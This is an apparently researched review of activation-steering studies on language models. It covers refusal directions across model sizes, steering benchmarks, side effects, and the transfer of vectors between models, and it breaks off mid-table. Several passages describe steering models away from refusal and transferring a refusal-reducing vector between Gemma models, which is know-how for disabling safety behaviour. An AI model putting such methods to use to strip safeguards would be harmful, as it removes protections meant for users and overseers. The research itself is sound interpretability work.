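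A phrase list that detects refusals well in one model may miss them in a larger model from the same family, because wording can change with size. Arditi and colleagues used such a list for full replies, counting a refusal whenever the text contained one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, reports that the rate of apology or regret was 14% in Qwen3-8B and 61% in Qwen3-32B, though a Llama pair with 8 and 70 billion parameters barely differed in style.

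### Steering three sizes of Llama 2

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal gets harder to steer as models grow. They gave the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models multiple-choice questions, such as a request for help stealing money with a refusal and a cheerful list of tips as the possible replies. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for refusing and complying answers and rescaled it to a standard length. They then added the vector at each layer in turn and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed, and did the same when subtracting it.

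Steering worked best at a relative depth of about 0.4 in all three models, or roughly layers 13, 16 and 32. The directions that Arditi and colleagues selected in the same models came from layers 14, 26 and 21. The layers nearly match in the 7B model but are ten or eleven apart in the larger ones. The two studies used different prompts and different criteria for the best layer, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Still, predictions of the best layer for a new model shouldn't be much more precise than "somewhere around the middle".

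The best layers for adding and subtracting the vector were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B and the same in the 70B. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models may separate features more finely, which would allow more precise steering. These three results are weak evidence for that, since a shift of one layer in one model could break the pattern.

At every size, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering toward it. The paper's explanation is that safety training has already pushed these models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room for more. This seems plausible because the test consists of dangerous requests, for which a chat model already picks the refusing answer most of the time.

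The headline result is that the effect shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues fitted a curve to the peak effect y for a model with x billion parameters:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7B and 13B, and the further fivefold increase to 70B barely changes the value. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit almost any three points that fall and then level off, so the good fit is weak evidence that the decline is exponential. At 2 billion parameters the formula gives 1.12, which is impossible if y is a change in probability, so it can't be used to estimate the value for Gemma-2B-IT.

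### Weaker steering or a weaker push?

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. A simpler possibility is that the vector was smaller relative to the activations in those models. Ali and colleagues gave the vectors a standard length but, unlike Raj in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), did not report that length relative to the usual size of the activations.

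Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, varied both the strength and the layer of steering in Llama 3 8B and 70B. In the 8B model, steering increased the intended behaviour at multipliers up to about 2 and backfired beyond that. In the 70B model, it kept working up to about 6. The peak effect was the same in both models, but the 70B model needed a larger multiplier to reach it. Comparing the two only at a multiplier of 1 would therefore make the larger model seem harder to steer and understate what steering could achieve in it.

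That experiment covered personality traits, political bias and behaviours such as power-seeking, but not refusal, so it doesn't settle the Llama 2 question. It does show that testing only one steering strength can't settle it, and Ali and colleagues list stronger vectors as future work. Steering also doesn't always weaken as models grow. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that in Pythia, a family of base models built for research, the average effect of steering toward chosen concepts grew about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, levelling off after 2.8 billion.

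### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues pooled all their harmful requests, so they could not see whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests that leave out essential information, and requests that treat the model as a person, for instance by assuming it has a body.

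The directions were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the hate speech and crime directions had a similarity of 0.92. At the other extreme, the direction for incomplete requests and one built from XSTest, a dataset about excessive caution, scored −0.06. Sampling noise doesn't explain these gaps, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of request usually scored above 0.95.

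But the directions had similar effects when used for steering. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, balanced so that a model would refuse half of each group without steering. On Gemma, all 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% in both groups. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, ten of the 11 raised both rates to at least 85%. The direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and essentially none on Qwen.

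The directions differed most in the kind of refusal they produced. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma stressed that it was only an AI and couldn't act in the world. With the direction from incomplete requests, it tended to reply that it didn't understand. This part of the finding was less consistent across models. A language model acting as judge classified all of Gemma's refusals under the first direction as about its capabilities, but the same kind of direction most often produced safety refusals in Llama and Qwen.

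Strong steering also accounts for some of the similarity in refusal rates. At a multiplier of 100, Gemma refused nearly every prompt, whichever direction was used. At 60, the seven directions related to safety and content policy made the model refuse 96% to 100% of harmless prompts, while the four for incomplete or impossible requests ranged from 47% to 71%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves approach near-identical behaviour at high strength. The directions therefore seem to control much the same thing, but some produce fewer refusals at the same multiplier.

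### How both results can hold

Two vectors can point in quite different directions and still share the part that matters for a decision. Suppose activations have three numbers and the later layers refuse whenever the first number is above 3. Take two steering vectors:

u = (1, 2, 0)

v = (1, 0, 2)

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.2. But each adds 1 to the first number per unit of strength, so either vector moves an activation of (0, 0, 0) into refusal once its strength exceeds 3. The other two numbers could still affect how the model words its refusal.

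Evidence from inside the models is consistent with this. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find which features fired more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. At a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, 893 of the 16,384 features were in the top thousand for all 11 kinds of refusal. Besides these shared features, they found others tied to particular subjects or styles.

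Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found a similar result with a different method in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They produced refusal vectors with three training methods and traced which connections between a model's components carried each vector's effect to the output. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by about 90%. The connections identified for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another, whereas random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10%. The vectors differed in training method rather than in the kind of refusal, so the experiment complements the eleven-direction result but does not replicate it.

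The 2024 finding shows that a single direction is enough to switch refusal on, but not that it is the only such direction or that every refusal depends on it. When Joad and colleagues suppressed a direction derived from safety refusals, many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests remained. Arditi and colleagues had already warned that the meaning of their directions was unclear, and that the directions might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

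### How far up the refinement goes

The eleven-direction result has been tested on a much narrower range of model sizes than the original result. All three main models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues added Qwen 1.8B only for the suppression test, where the three directions with the broadest effect were the same as in Qwen 7B. They did not repeat the steering comparison at that size, and they make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, which may have more redundant mechanisms for refusing.

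In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that refusal depends on several directions in activation space. Larger Qwen 2.5 models appeared to support more of these directions, possibly because their activation vectors are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B). If that trend continues, studies of small models will tend to make refusal look simpler than it is in large ones.

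Newer models may also differ in ways unrelated to size. All 13 models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that in GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, the written reasoning could sway the model toward either refusing or complying.

A researcher who finds a refusal direction in Gemma-2B-IT can reasonably expect the same method to find one in a conventional 70-billion-parameter chat model, probably away from the earliest and latest layers. They will need to search again for the right layer and strength. No finding from the small model would justify assuming that this direction fully explains how the larger model decides to refuse.

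## Steering toward chosen concepts and behaviours

Besides changing behaviours that chat models already have, such as refusal, researchers want to steer models toward arbitrary concepts and styles, and they have invented dozens of methods for doing so. The method that works best on a two-billion-parameter model may not work best on a larger one. The most direct evidence on this comes from two benchmarks, AxBench and SteerScope, which both used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

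### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests for each of 500 concepts, which come from the automatically written labels of Gemma Scope's dictionary directions. In the detection test, a method has to separate texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it toward the concept. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction is to write a soup recipe, a good answer is a readable recipe that also mentions the bridge.

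GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0, so a method can't do well by making the model just repeat the name of the bridge. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

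AxBench compared difference-in-means vectors, linear probes and sparse autoencoder directions with several other methods. One was ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, which trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it. Another was prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction to bring in the concept, and this was placed before the user's request. The comparison also included LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's parameters, and LoReFT, which trains edits to the model's activations.

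| Steering score (0 to 2) | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 38% | 77% | 48% | 74% |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
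| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model give the fairest comparison between the two sizes because they are at nearly the same relative depth. The ranking of the eleven methods scored at both layers held from 2B to 9B, apart from two swaps between neighbours with almost equal scores.

The gap between prompting and ReFT-r1 widened as prompting rose from 0.73 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1 fell from 0.51 to 0.40. ReFT-r1 was close behind prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model, and a researcher who tested only that model might have concluded that steering had nearly caught up. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 never scored above 0.63. This is probably because larger models follow instructions better, which helps a prompt but not a steering vector.

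The methods ranked differently on detection. Difference in means had the highest average AUROC, 0.942, in a statistical tie with the linear probe and ReFT-r1. Sparse autoencoders averaged only 0.695, partly because their directions were chosen by label. Choosing directions by their performance on labelled examples raised the average to 0.917 but did not improve steering, where these directions had an average score of 0.157, against 0.165 for those chosen by label. The gap between detection and steering was even clearer for linear probes, which had an AUROC of 0.940 but the second-lowest steering score of all the methods.

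The detection scores also call for some caution, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which means vocabulary alone separates most of the test texts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the concept labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas, which is another reason not to treat the result as conclusive about sparse autoencoders.

### SteerScope and the layer problem

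*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 15 metrics. Its benchmark, SteerScope, keeps AxBench's three ratings and adds tests of side effects, performance in other languages and dependence on training data.

Methods that act at a single layer used layer 20 in both models, because the developers of three of them had used that layer. This makes the results easier to compare with the original papers, but layer 20 is late in the 2B model and near the middle of the 9B, so differences between the models could come from the layer's relative depth rather than model size.

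In AxBench, steering with difference in means at layer 20 scores 0.178 in the 2B model and 0.322 in the 9B, which makes the larger model look much easier to steer. Almost all of this gap arises because layer 20 is relatively earlier in the 9B. At layer 31, the 9B scores 0.158, slightly below the 2B at layer 20. The earlier layers tested in the two models also score similarly, at 0.297 for the 2B and 0.322 for the 9B.

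The next table lists each method's gain in overall SteerScope score over the unsteered model, on English prompts with the full training data.

| Method | Where it acts | Gain at 2B | Gain at 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | every layer | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | four layers | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Prompt written by a language model | input text | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| LoRA | four layers | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Fixed prompt | input text | 0.60 | 0.98 |
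| HyperSteer | layer 20 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| ReFT-r1 | layer 20 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Supervised steering vector | layer 20 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| S-PSR | layer 20 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Difference in means | layer 20 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Sparse autoencoder | layer 20 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Random direction | layer 20 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

A-PSR and S-PSR both train a steering direction together with a gate that adjusts its strength at every token, but A-PSR steers at all layers and S-PSR only at layer 20. From 2B to 9B, the gain from A-PSR grew by 0.23 and the gain from S-PSR by 0.61. This difference suggests that larger models being easier to steer doesn't fully explain the results, since that should have improved both methods by more similar amounts. Layer 20 may be too late in the 2B model, a problem that A-PSR avoids by also steering at earlier layers. Running S-PSR at layer 12 of the 2B model, which matches the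 relative depth of layer 20 in the 9B, would be an easy test.

Even with this confound, the rankings at the two sizes are similar. Over all 23 methods, the rank correlation between the gains at 2B and 9B is about 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. A-PSR comes first at both sizes, and sparse autoencoders stay in the bottom third. The middle of the ranking is less stable. S-PSR rises from twelfth to fourth, and the supervised steering vector drops from eleventh to nineteenth. A test on the 2B model alone would have identified most of the weak methods but underrated S-PSR.

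Some changes in rank between the 2B and 9B models may come from training settings. The supervised steering vector, which is trained to make example answers more probable, used the same settings at both sizes, and these may suit the 2B model better. LoRA did worse on the 9B model, where its learning rate was more than five times as high. Results also differ between benchmarks. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the supervised vector had an overall score of 0.001 in AxBench but a gain of 0.36 in SteerScope. The cause must be something other than size or layer, such as the training data or the way each team set up the method.

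The amount of training data also matters. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR gained 0.63 at 2B and 0.91 at 9B, less than prompting at both sizes. Difference in means gained just 0.03 at 2B and 0.21 at 9B. Its 2B results varied by more than 0.03 between different sets of 24 examples, so a single small dataset could make the method look useless on a 2B model.

Both benchmarks depend on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that Wu and colleagues checked these ratings against those of five people. GPT-4o-mini was no worse than a human rater: its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's, compared with 0.57 among the people. With agreement this moderate, small differences between methods shouldn't count for much.

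### The cost in side effects

With full training data, A-PSR beat prompting on the overall score at both sizes. SteerScope's main finding is that A-PSR also had larger side effects. The benchmark has eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and wrongful refusals. The composite side effect is the average decline across the eleven measures, with each decline expressed as a fraction of that measure's possible range.

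At its chosen strength, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points at 2B and 1.30 at 9B. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the eleven measures worsened by an average of 11% to 12% of their range. No activation method at either size expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger composite side effect.

This conclusion could depend on giving all eleven measures equal weight, so the team checked it with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of the draws at 2B and 99.9% at 9B, no other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figures were 89% and 92%. Steering is still useful because its strength is adjustable and A-PSR can express a concept more strongly than the prompts did, so someone who wants the strongest possible effect and can accept some damage might choose it.

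Some side effects of steering may be hard to see in small models. Different side-effect measures ranked the steering methods more consistently at 9B than at 2B. SteerScope suggests this may be because the 2B model already fails many of the harder questions, so steering can't make those answers worse. If so, a method that looks harmless on a small model may damage abilities that only a larger model has.

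Side effects also grew when prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The vectors, trained on English, usually still introduced the concept, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent. In these languages, difference in means kept 46% of its overall gain at 2B and 88% at 9B, while A-PSR kept 92% and 96%. For difference in means, part of the improvement at 9B could again come from steering at an earlier relative depth.

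### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can make a model more long-winded or less cautious without changing its test score. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such changes in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as empathy, conciseness and admitting uncertainty, and steered with each vector at five strengths. Gemma 4 31B then scored each reply for all 67 behaviours. The resulting matrix shows how much each behaviour changes when the model is steered toward another. Building it took about 128,000 replies per model.

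Steering with vectors that reliably changed their own target behaviour also had a significant effect on another behaviour in 33% of possible pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Random directions changed scores very little. The vectors were applied 46% to 47% of the way through all three models, so depth does not confound the comparison.

These results don't establish that behaviours become more entangled as models grow, since Qwen has fewer parameters than Gemma 3 12B and at least as many side effects. Ong and colleagues also steered each model over the widest range of strengths that left its text intact. This range extended to higher strengths in Gemma 3 12B than in the 4B, and stronger steering makes side effects easier to detect. They therefore compare effect sizes only within a model, and the same caution seems right for the number of side effects.

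The structure of the side effects was more stable. In all three models, about 64% of the variation was explained by a single pattern, in which some vectors made replies more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and explanation, and others made them terse. Many effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

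A common shortcut for predicting the side effects of steering is to measure the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, it can't capture cases where the first vector affects the second's target behaviour more than the second affects the first's. Even its best variant explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects in any of the three models. Similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict a vector's effect on refusal, so being nearly orthogonal to that direction doesn't make a new vector safe.

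Ong and colleagues instead predict the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j from ordinary, unsteered text:

predicted effect = r_j · (W v_i)

Here v_i is the steering vector, W is a map that estimates how a change at the steering layer will look four or five layers later, and r_j is a probe for the other behaviour at that later layer. For the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The same procedure worked in all three models, but each needed its own map and probes.

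In the Gemma models, steering's side effects on safety-related behaviours were mostly separate from the general shift toward longer or shorter replies, but in Qwen they were closely tied to it. A researcher who steered Gemma toward fuller explanations and saw little change in refusals couldn't assume the same for Qwen. A language model scored the replies. A second model largely agreed with it, but in a blind check by one human rater, the first model's ranking of replies met the preset standard for only four of 15 behaviours.

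### Too much steering

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, examined steering strength more closely. They made difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, formatting habits, public figures and forms of misconduct such as deception, and tried multipliers from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. As the multiplier increased, the target behaviour grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate multiplier, and then faded as the model's text broke down. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range.

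AxBench shows a similar curve in both Gemma models, but only at the earlier layers. At the later layers, the concept rating roughly kept rising with steering strength, even as relevance fell. Bas and Novak steered at layer 15 of 32, which fits the earlier-layer pattern. The shape of the curve therefore seems to depend more on the depth of the steered layer than on model size, at least up to 9 billion parameters. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, Llama 3 70B tolerated stronger steering than the 8B, so the position of the peak may still depend on size.

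Results also depended heavily on the type of behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a model's general disposition but can't supply facts about Marie Curie. They also found that the distance between a behaviour's positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with how well its vector steered.

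These scores measure only the behaviour. Average relevance was 44 under steering and about 80 with prompts, so the personality vectors would have done much worse on AxBench's combined score. All the steering was on one model at one layer, so the study can't show whether any of these differences depend on model size.

### Methods that worked in one family

Most papers that introduce a steering method test it on a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tests three well-known methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and about 70 billion parameters.

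DoLa is meant to make answers more factual, and it doesn't change activations at all. It converts an earlier layer's activation into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and compares them with the model's real output:

score = log(final probability ÷ earlier probability)

Tokens that gain probability in the later layers score higher. The idea is that factual knowledge emerges gradually, so the right answer should gain more than a wrong one.

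The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. To make a function vector for finding antonyms, an experimenter gives the model prompts with ten examples each, averages the outputs of the most important attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and adds these averages together. A task vector is simply the whole activation at one layer after the model has read five examples. One formula covers how both are used on a new prompt without examples:

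h' = αh + λv

For a function vector, α is 1, so the vector is added to the activation as in ordinary steering. For a task vector, α is 0 and λ is 1, so the vector replaces the activation.

The original DoLa results covered only Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed an improvement on Llama 1 7B, from 26% to 32% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Pythia 6.9B improved by three points. None of the other eight models improved on this measure, and three got worse, including Llama 2 70B and Qwen 2 72B. On another TruthfulQA measure, DoLa had originally appeared to raise Llama 1 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.64, but after Da Silva and colleagues corrected the calculation, the score with DoLa was 0.52.

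DoLa probably fails because its assumption about how knowledge emerges is wrong. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low through the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing the output with an early layer therefore does little to show which answer is right.

For the other two methods, the team used 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table shows how often a vector recovered a given share of the accuracy the same model achieved with five examples in its prompt.

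| Share of five-example accuracy | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors came within a tenth of the target in only a fifth of the combinations of model and task. Searching over the layer, the strength and the number of attention heads raised this to about half, a generous figure because it counts only the best result from a large search for each combination. Poor settings caused many of the apparent failures, but many models still failed after the settings were improved.

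Model size explains only a little of this. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters and were less reliable in smaller ones, so a failure on a small model might not carry over to a large one. Function vectors showed no such pattern. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, about ten attention heads had been enough for a good function vector, but in a Mistral model of similar size, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads.

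Da Silva and colleagues found no explanation in the number of layers, the length of activations, the vocabulary or other design choices. They did notice that Gemma 2 9B was unusual in that its early activations, when converted into token probabilities, already gave one token almost all the probability. They point out that Google trained this model by distillation, which is also true of Gemma 2 2B. One unusual model isn't enough to establish a cause, but if distillation is responsible, then Gemma 2 2B, the most popular testbed for this research, is a poor choice for methods like DoLa.

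### The same method on different tasks

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, developed AUSteer, which changes at most 100 individual numbers in the model's activations instead of adding a whole vector. It begins with pairs of good and bad answers. For each number, it counts how often the value is higher for the good answer, and it keeps the numbers with the most consistent differences. If a number is higher for the good answer in a share r of the pairs, AUSteer changes its value x to:

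x' = x + αrx

With r = 0.9 and α = 1, AUSteer multiplies the number by 1.9. If the number is usually lower for good answers, AUSteer shrinks it instead.

Feng and colleagues mostly measured whether AUSteer helps models answer questions correctly. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised average accuracy over five tests of common sense and arithmetic from 78.2% to 84.0%. On Gemma 2 27B, it raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 63.6% to 67.3% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. The 9B model gained 0.6 and 3.6 points on these two tests, so there is no sign here that the gains shrink with size. Feng and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, with its parameters rounded to four bits, and concluded that AUSteer works on larger models too.

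AUSteer had practically no effect in SteerScope. The overall score fell by 0.01 on both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about the same as for a random direction at 2B. This doesn't necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues, because SteerScope used a different task and changed only ten numbers, while the original work allowed up to 100. Multiplying a number that is close to zero leaves it close to zero, so AUSteer can strengthen information the model is already using but may be unable to introduce an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in a soup recipe. Both studies tested Gemma 2 9B, and whether AUSteer works on that model depends on the task.

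### How little of this reaches the largest models

AxBench and SteerScope, the only studies here that rank a wide range of steering methods, tested models only up to 9 billion parameters. The side-effect matrices cover models up to 12 billion. Da Silva and colleagues and Feng and colleagues reached about 70 billion, but mainly with short tasks that have a right answer, and models of that size are still far from the frontier. Steering is also possible in larger models. Goodfire has steered the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, and Anthropic has steered emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither result shows which method would work best at that scale, or whether prompting would keep its lead. The jump in prompting scores from 2B to 9B suggests that it would, but this compares only two sizes in one model family.

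## Moving a steering vector or probe from a small model to a larger one

In the experiments on refusal and on chosen concepts, researchers computed a new vector for every model. A harder test is to convert a small model's vector and see whether it works in a larger model.

The vector can't be moved to the larger model unchanged, partly because the two models' activations differ in length and partly because the same position can represent different things in each. Training starts from random parameters, so the 500th number in an activation might help to represent politeness in one model and French in another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) shows this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. On trivia questions, probes had an average AUROC of 0.966 in their own model and 0.480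 in the other, slightly worse than guessing. The average rose to 0.940 when the probes instead used comparisons between each activation and those of 300 shared reference inputs, so both models contained the information, but in different coordinates.

Models tuned from the same base model are an exception, because they start from the same parameters. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematics between the base, chat and maths versions of Qwen 2.5, and between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Most swaps helped without any conversion. But this works only between models of the same size, so it can't be used to move a vector from a 2B model to a 9B one.

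### Fitting a map

To connect two models, researchers run the same text through both and record a pair of activations for each token. They then look for a matrix W and a constant vector b that predict the large model's activation from the small model's:

h_large ≈ W·h_small + b

This is called an affine map. The usual way to fit it is to choose the W and b that minimise the average squared error:

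mean(‖W·h_small + b − h_large‖²)

The matrix W that maps activations from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns, or about 8.3 million numbers. The text used to fit it needs no labels, but pairing activations token by token requires both models to split the text into the same tokens. Most studies therefore stay within one model family.

A steering vector is a difference between two average activations, so the constant b cancels:

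(W·h₁ + b) − (W·h₂ + b) = W·(h₁ − h₂) = W·v

Probes need a map in the opposite direction. A probe from the small model can only score small-model activations, so the large model's activations have to be mapped down first:

h_small ≈ R·h_large + r

With p for the probe's weights and c for its constant, the score becomes:

score = p·(R·h_large + r) + c = (Rᵀp)·h_large + (p·r + c)

The converted probe has weights Rᵀp and constant p·r + c, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped. The constants matter here because leaving out p·r would shift every score by the same amount, which doesn't affect AUROC but can greatly reduce balanced accuracy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses both rules and fits the two maps separately, because W has no exact inverse when the models differ in width.

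### A worked example from two dimensions to three

Suppose the small model's activations have two numbers, the large model's have three, and the map turns (x, y) into (x + 5, 2y, x + y − 1). Then b is the constant (5, 0, −1), and W is the matrix that turns (x, y) into (x, 2y, x + y).

In the small model, polite replies average (3, 2) and impolite ones (1, 1), so the steering vector is v = (2, 1). The map turns the two averages into (8, 4, 4) and (6, 2, 1), which differ by (2, 2, 3). Applying W alone to v also gives (2, 2×1, 2 + 1) = (2, 2, 3).

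Including b by mistake would give (7, 2, 2). The same mistake with −v, the vector for impoliteness, would give (3, −2, −4). These two vectors should be exact opposites, but adding either one raises the first number.

Now take a small-model probe with score x + y − 3, which gives 2 for the polite average and −1 for the impolite one. The reverse map recovers x as the first number minus 5, and y as half the second number. Substituting these into the score gives the converted probe:

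score = first + 0.5 × second − 8

It gives 8 + 2 − 8 = 2 for (8, 4, 4) and 6 + 1 − 8 = −1 for (6, 2, 1), the same values as before. Converting the probe's weights with W would instead give (1, 2, 2), which makes y count twice as much as x, although the original probe weights them equally.

The toy map fits perfectly. Real ones don't, and whether a converted vector works depends on what the map loses.

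### From Gemma 2 2B to 9B

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokenizer and similar training data learn the same underlying features but represent them in different spaces, so an affine map should exist between those spaces. They fitted maps from Gemma 2 2B to 9B for both the base and chat models, using ten million tokens each. About a third of the text for the chat models came from real chatbot conversations.

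The paper tests steering the base models toward writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing French. In the chat models, it tests a vector that reduces refusal. This vector worked about as well after conversion from the 2B to the 9B as one computed in the 9B, and conversion in the other direction also worked. This is the paper's most convincing result because it rests on actual replies, though there were only 15 for each steering strength.

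The last test used multiple-choice questions about 13 traits, such as narcissism and the belief that humans aren't watching. Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model with its own vectors and with converted ones, and compared how strongly it preferred the answer that matched the trait. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. They are weaker evidence than they look, because the same model answered the same questions both times, so the correlation would be 1 even if neither vector had any effect. A converted random vector would have been a useful control.

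Bello and colleagues also included b when they converted vectors, the same mistake as in the toy example, so every converted vector contains the same offset. How much this matters depends on the size of b.

The paper also fits a linear map between the two models' Gemma Scope dictionaries, each with 16,384 directions, and wrongly treats an error of about 114 as low. Dictionary directions normally have length 1, so predicting zero everywhere would give an error of √16,384 = 128. Google trained the dictionaries separately, so direction 500 in one has no particular connection to direction 500 in the other. Even for unrelated dictionaries, a map with 3,584 inputs would reduce the error to about 113 by chance.

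### Model stitching

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, jointly fitted the upward and downward maps, penalizing round trips that didn't return the original activation. Their model pairs were Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For Gemma, they matched layer 20 of the 2B with layer 33 of the 9B, at relative depths of 77% and 79%. Bello and colleagues had used layer 20 in both.

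"Stitching" two models means running text through the first part of one, converting the activations, and finishing the computation in the other. Prediction loss, where lower is better, was 2.52 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.36 for the 9B. Starting in the 2B and finishing in the 9B gave 3.28, so the stitched model still predicts text, but less well than the 2B alone. The stitched GPT-2 pair nearly matched its smaller model, with a loss of 3.08 against 3.07 for GPT-2 small and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium.

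The steering test measured whether steering could make the Gemma base models answer English prompts in another language. The table shows the share of answers in the target language for eight of the 20 languages. Without steering, the share was never above 1%.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
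| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 7% | 56% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
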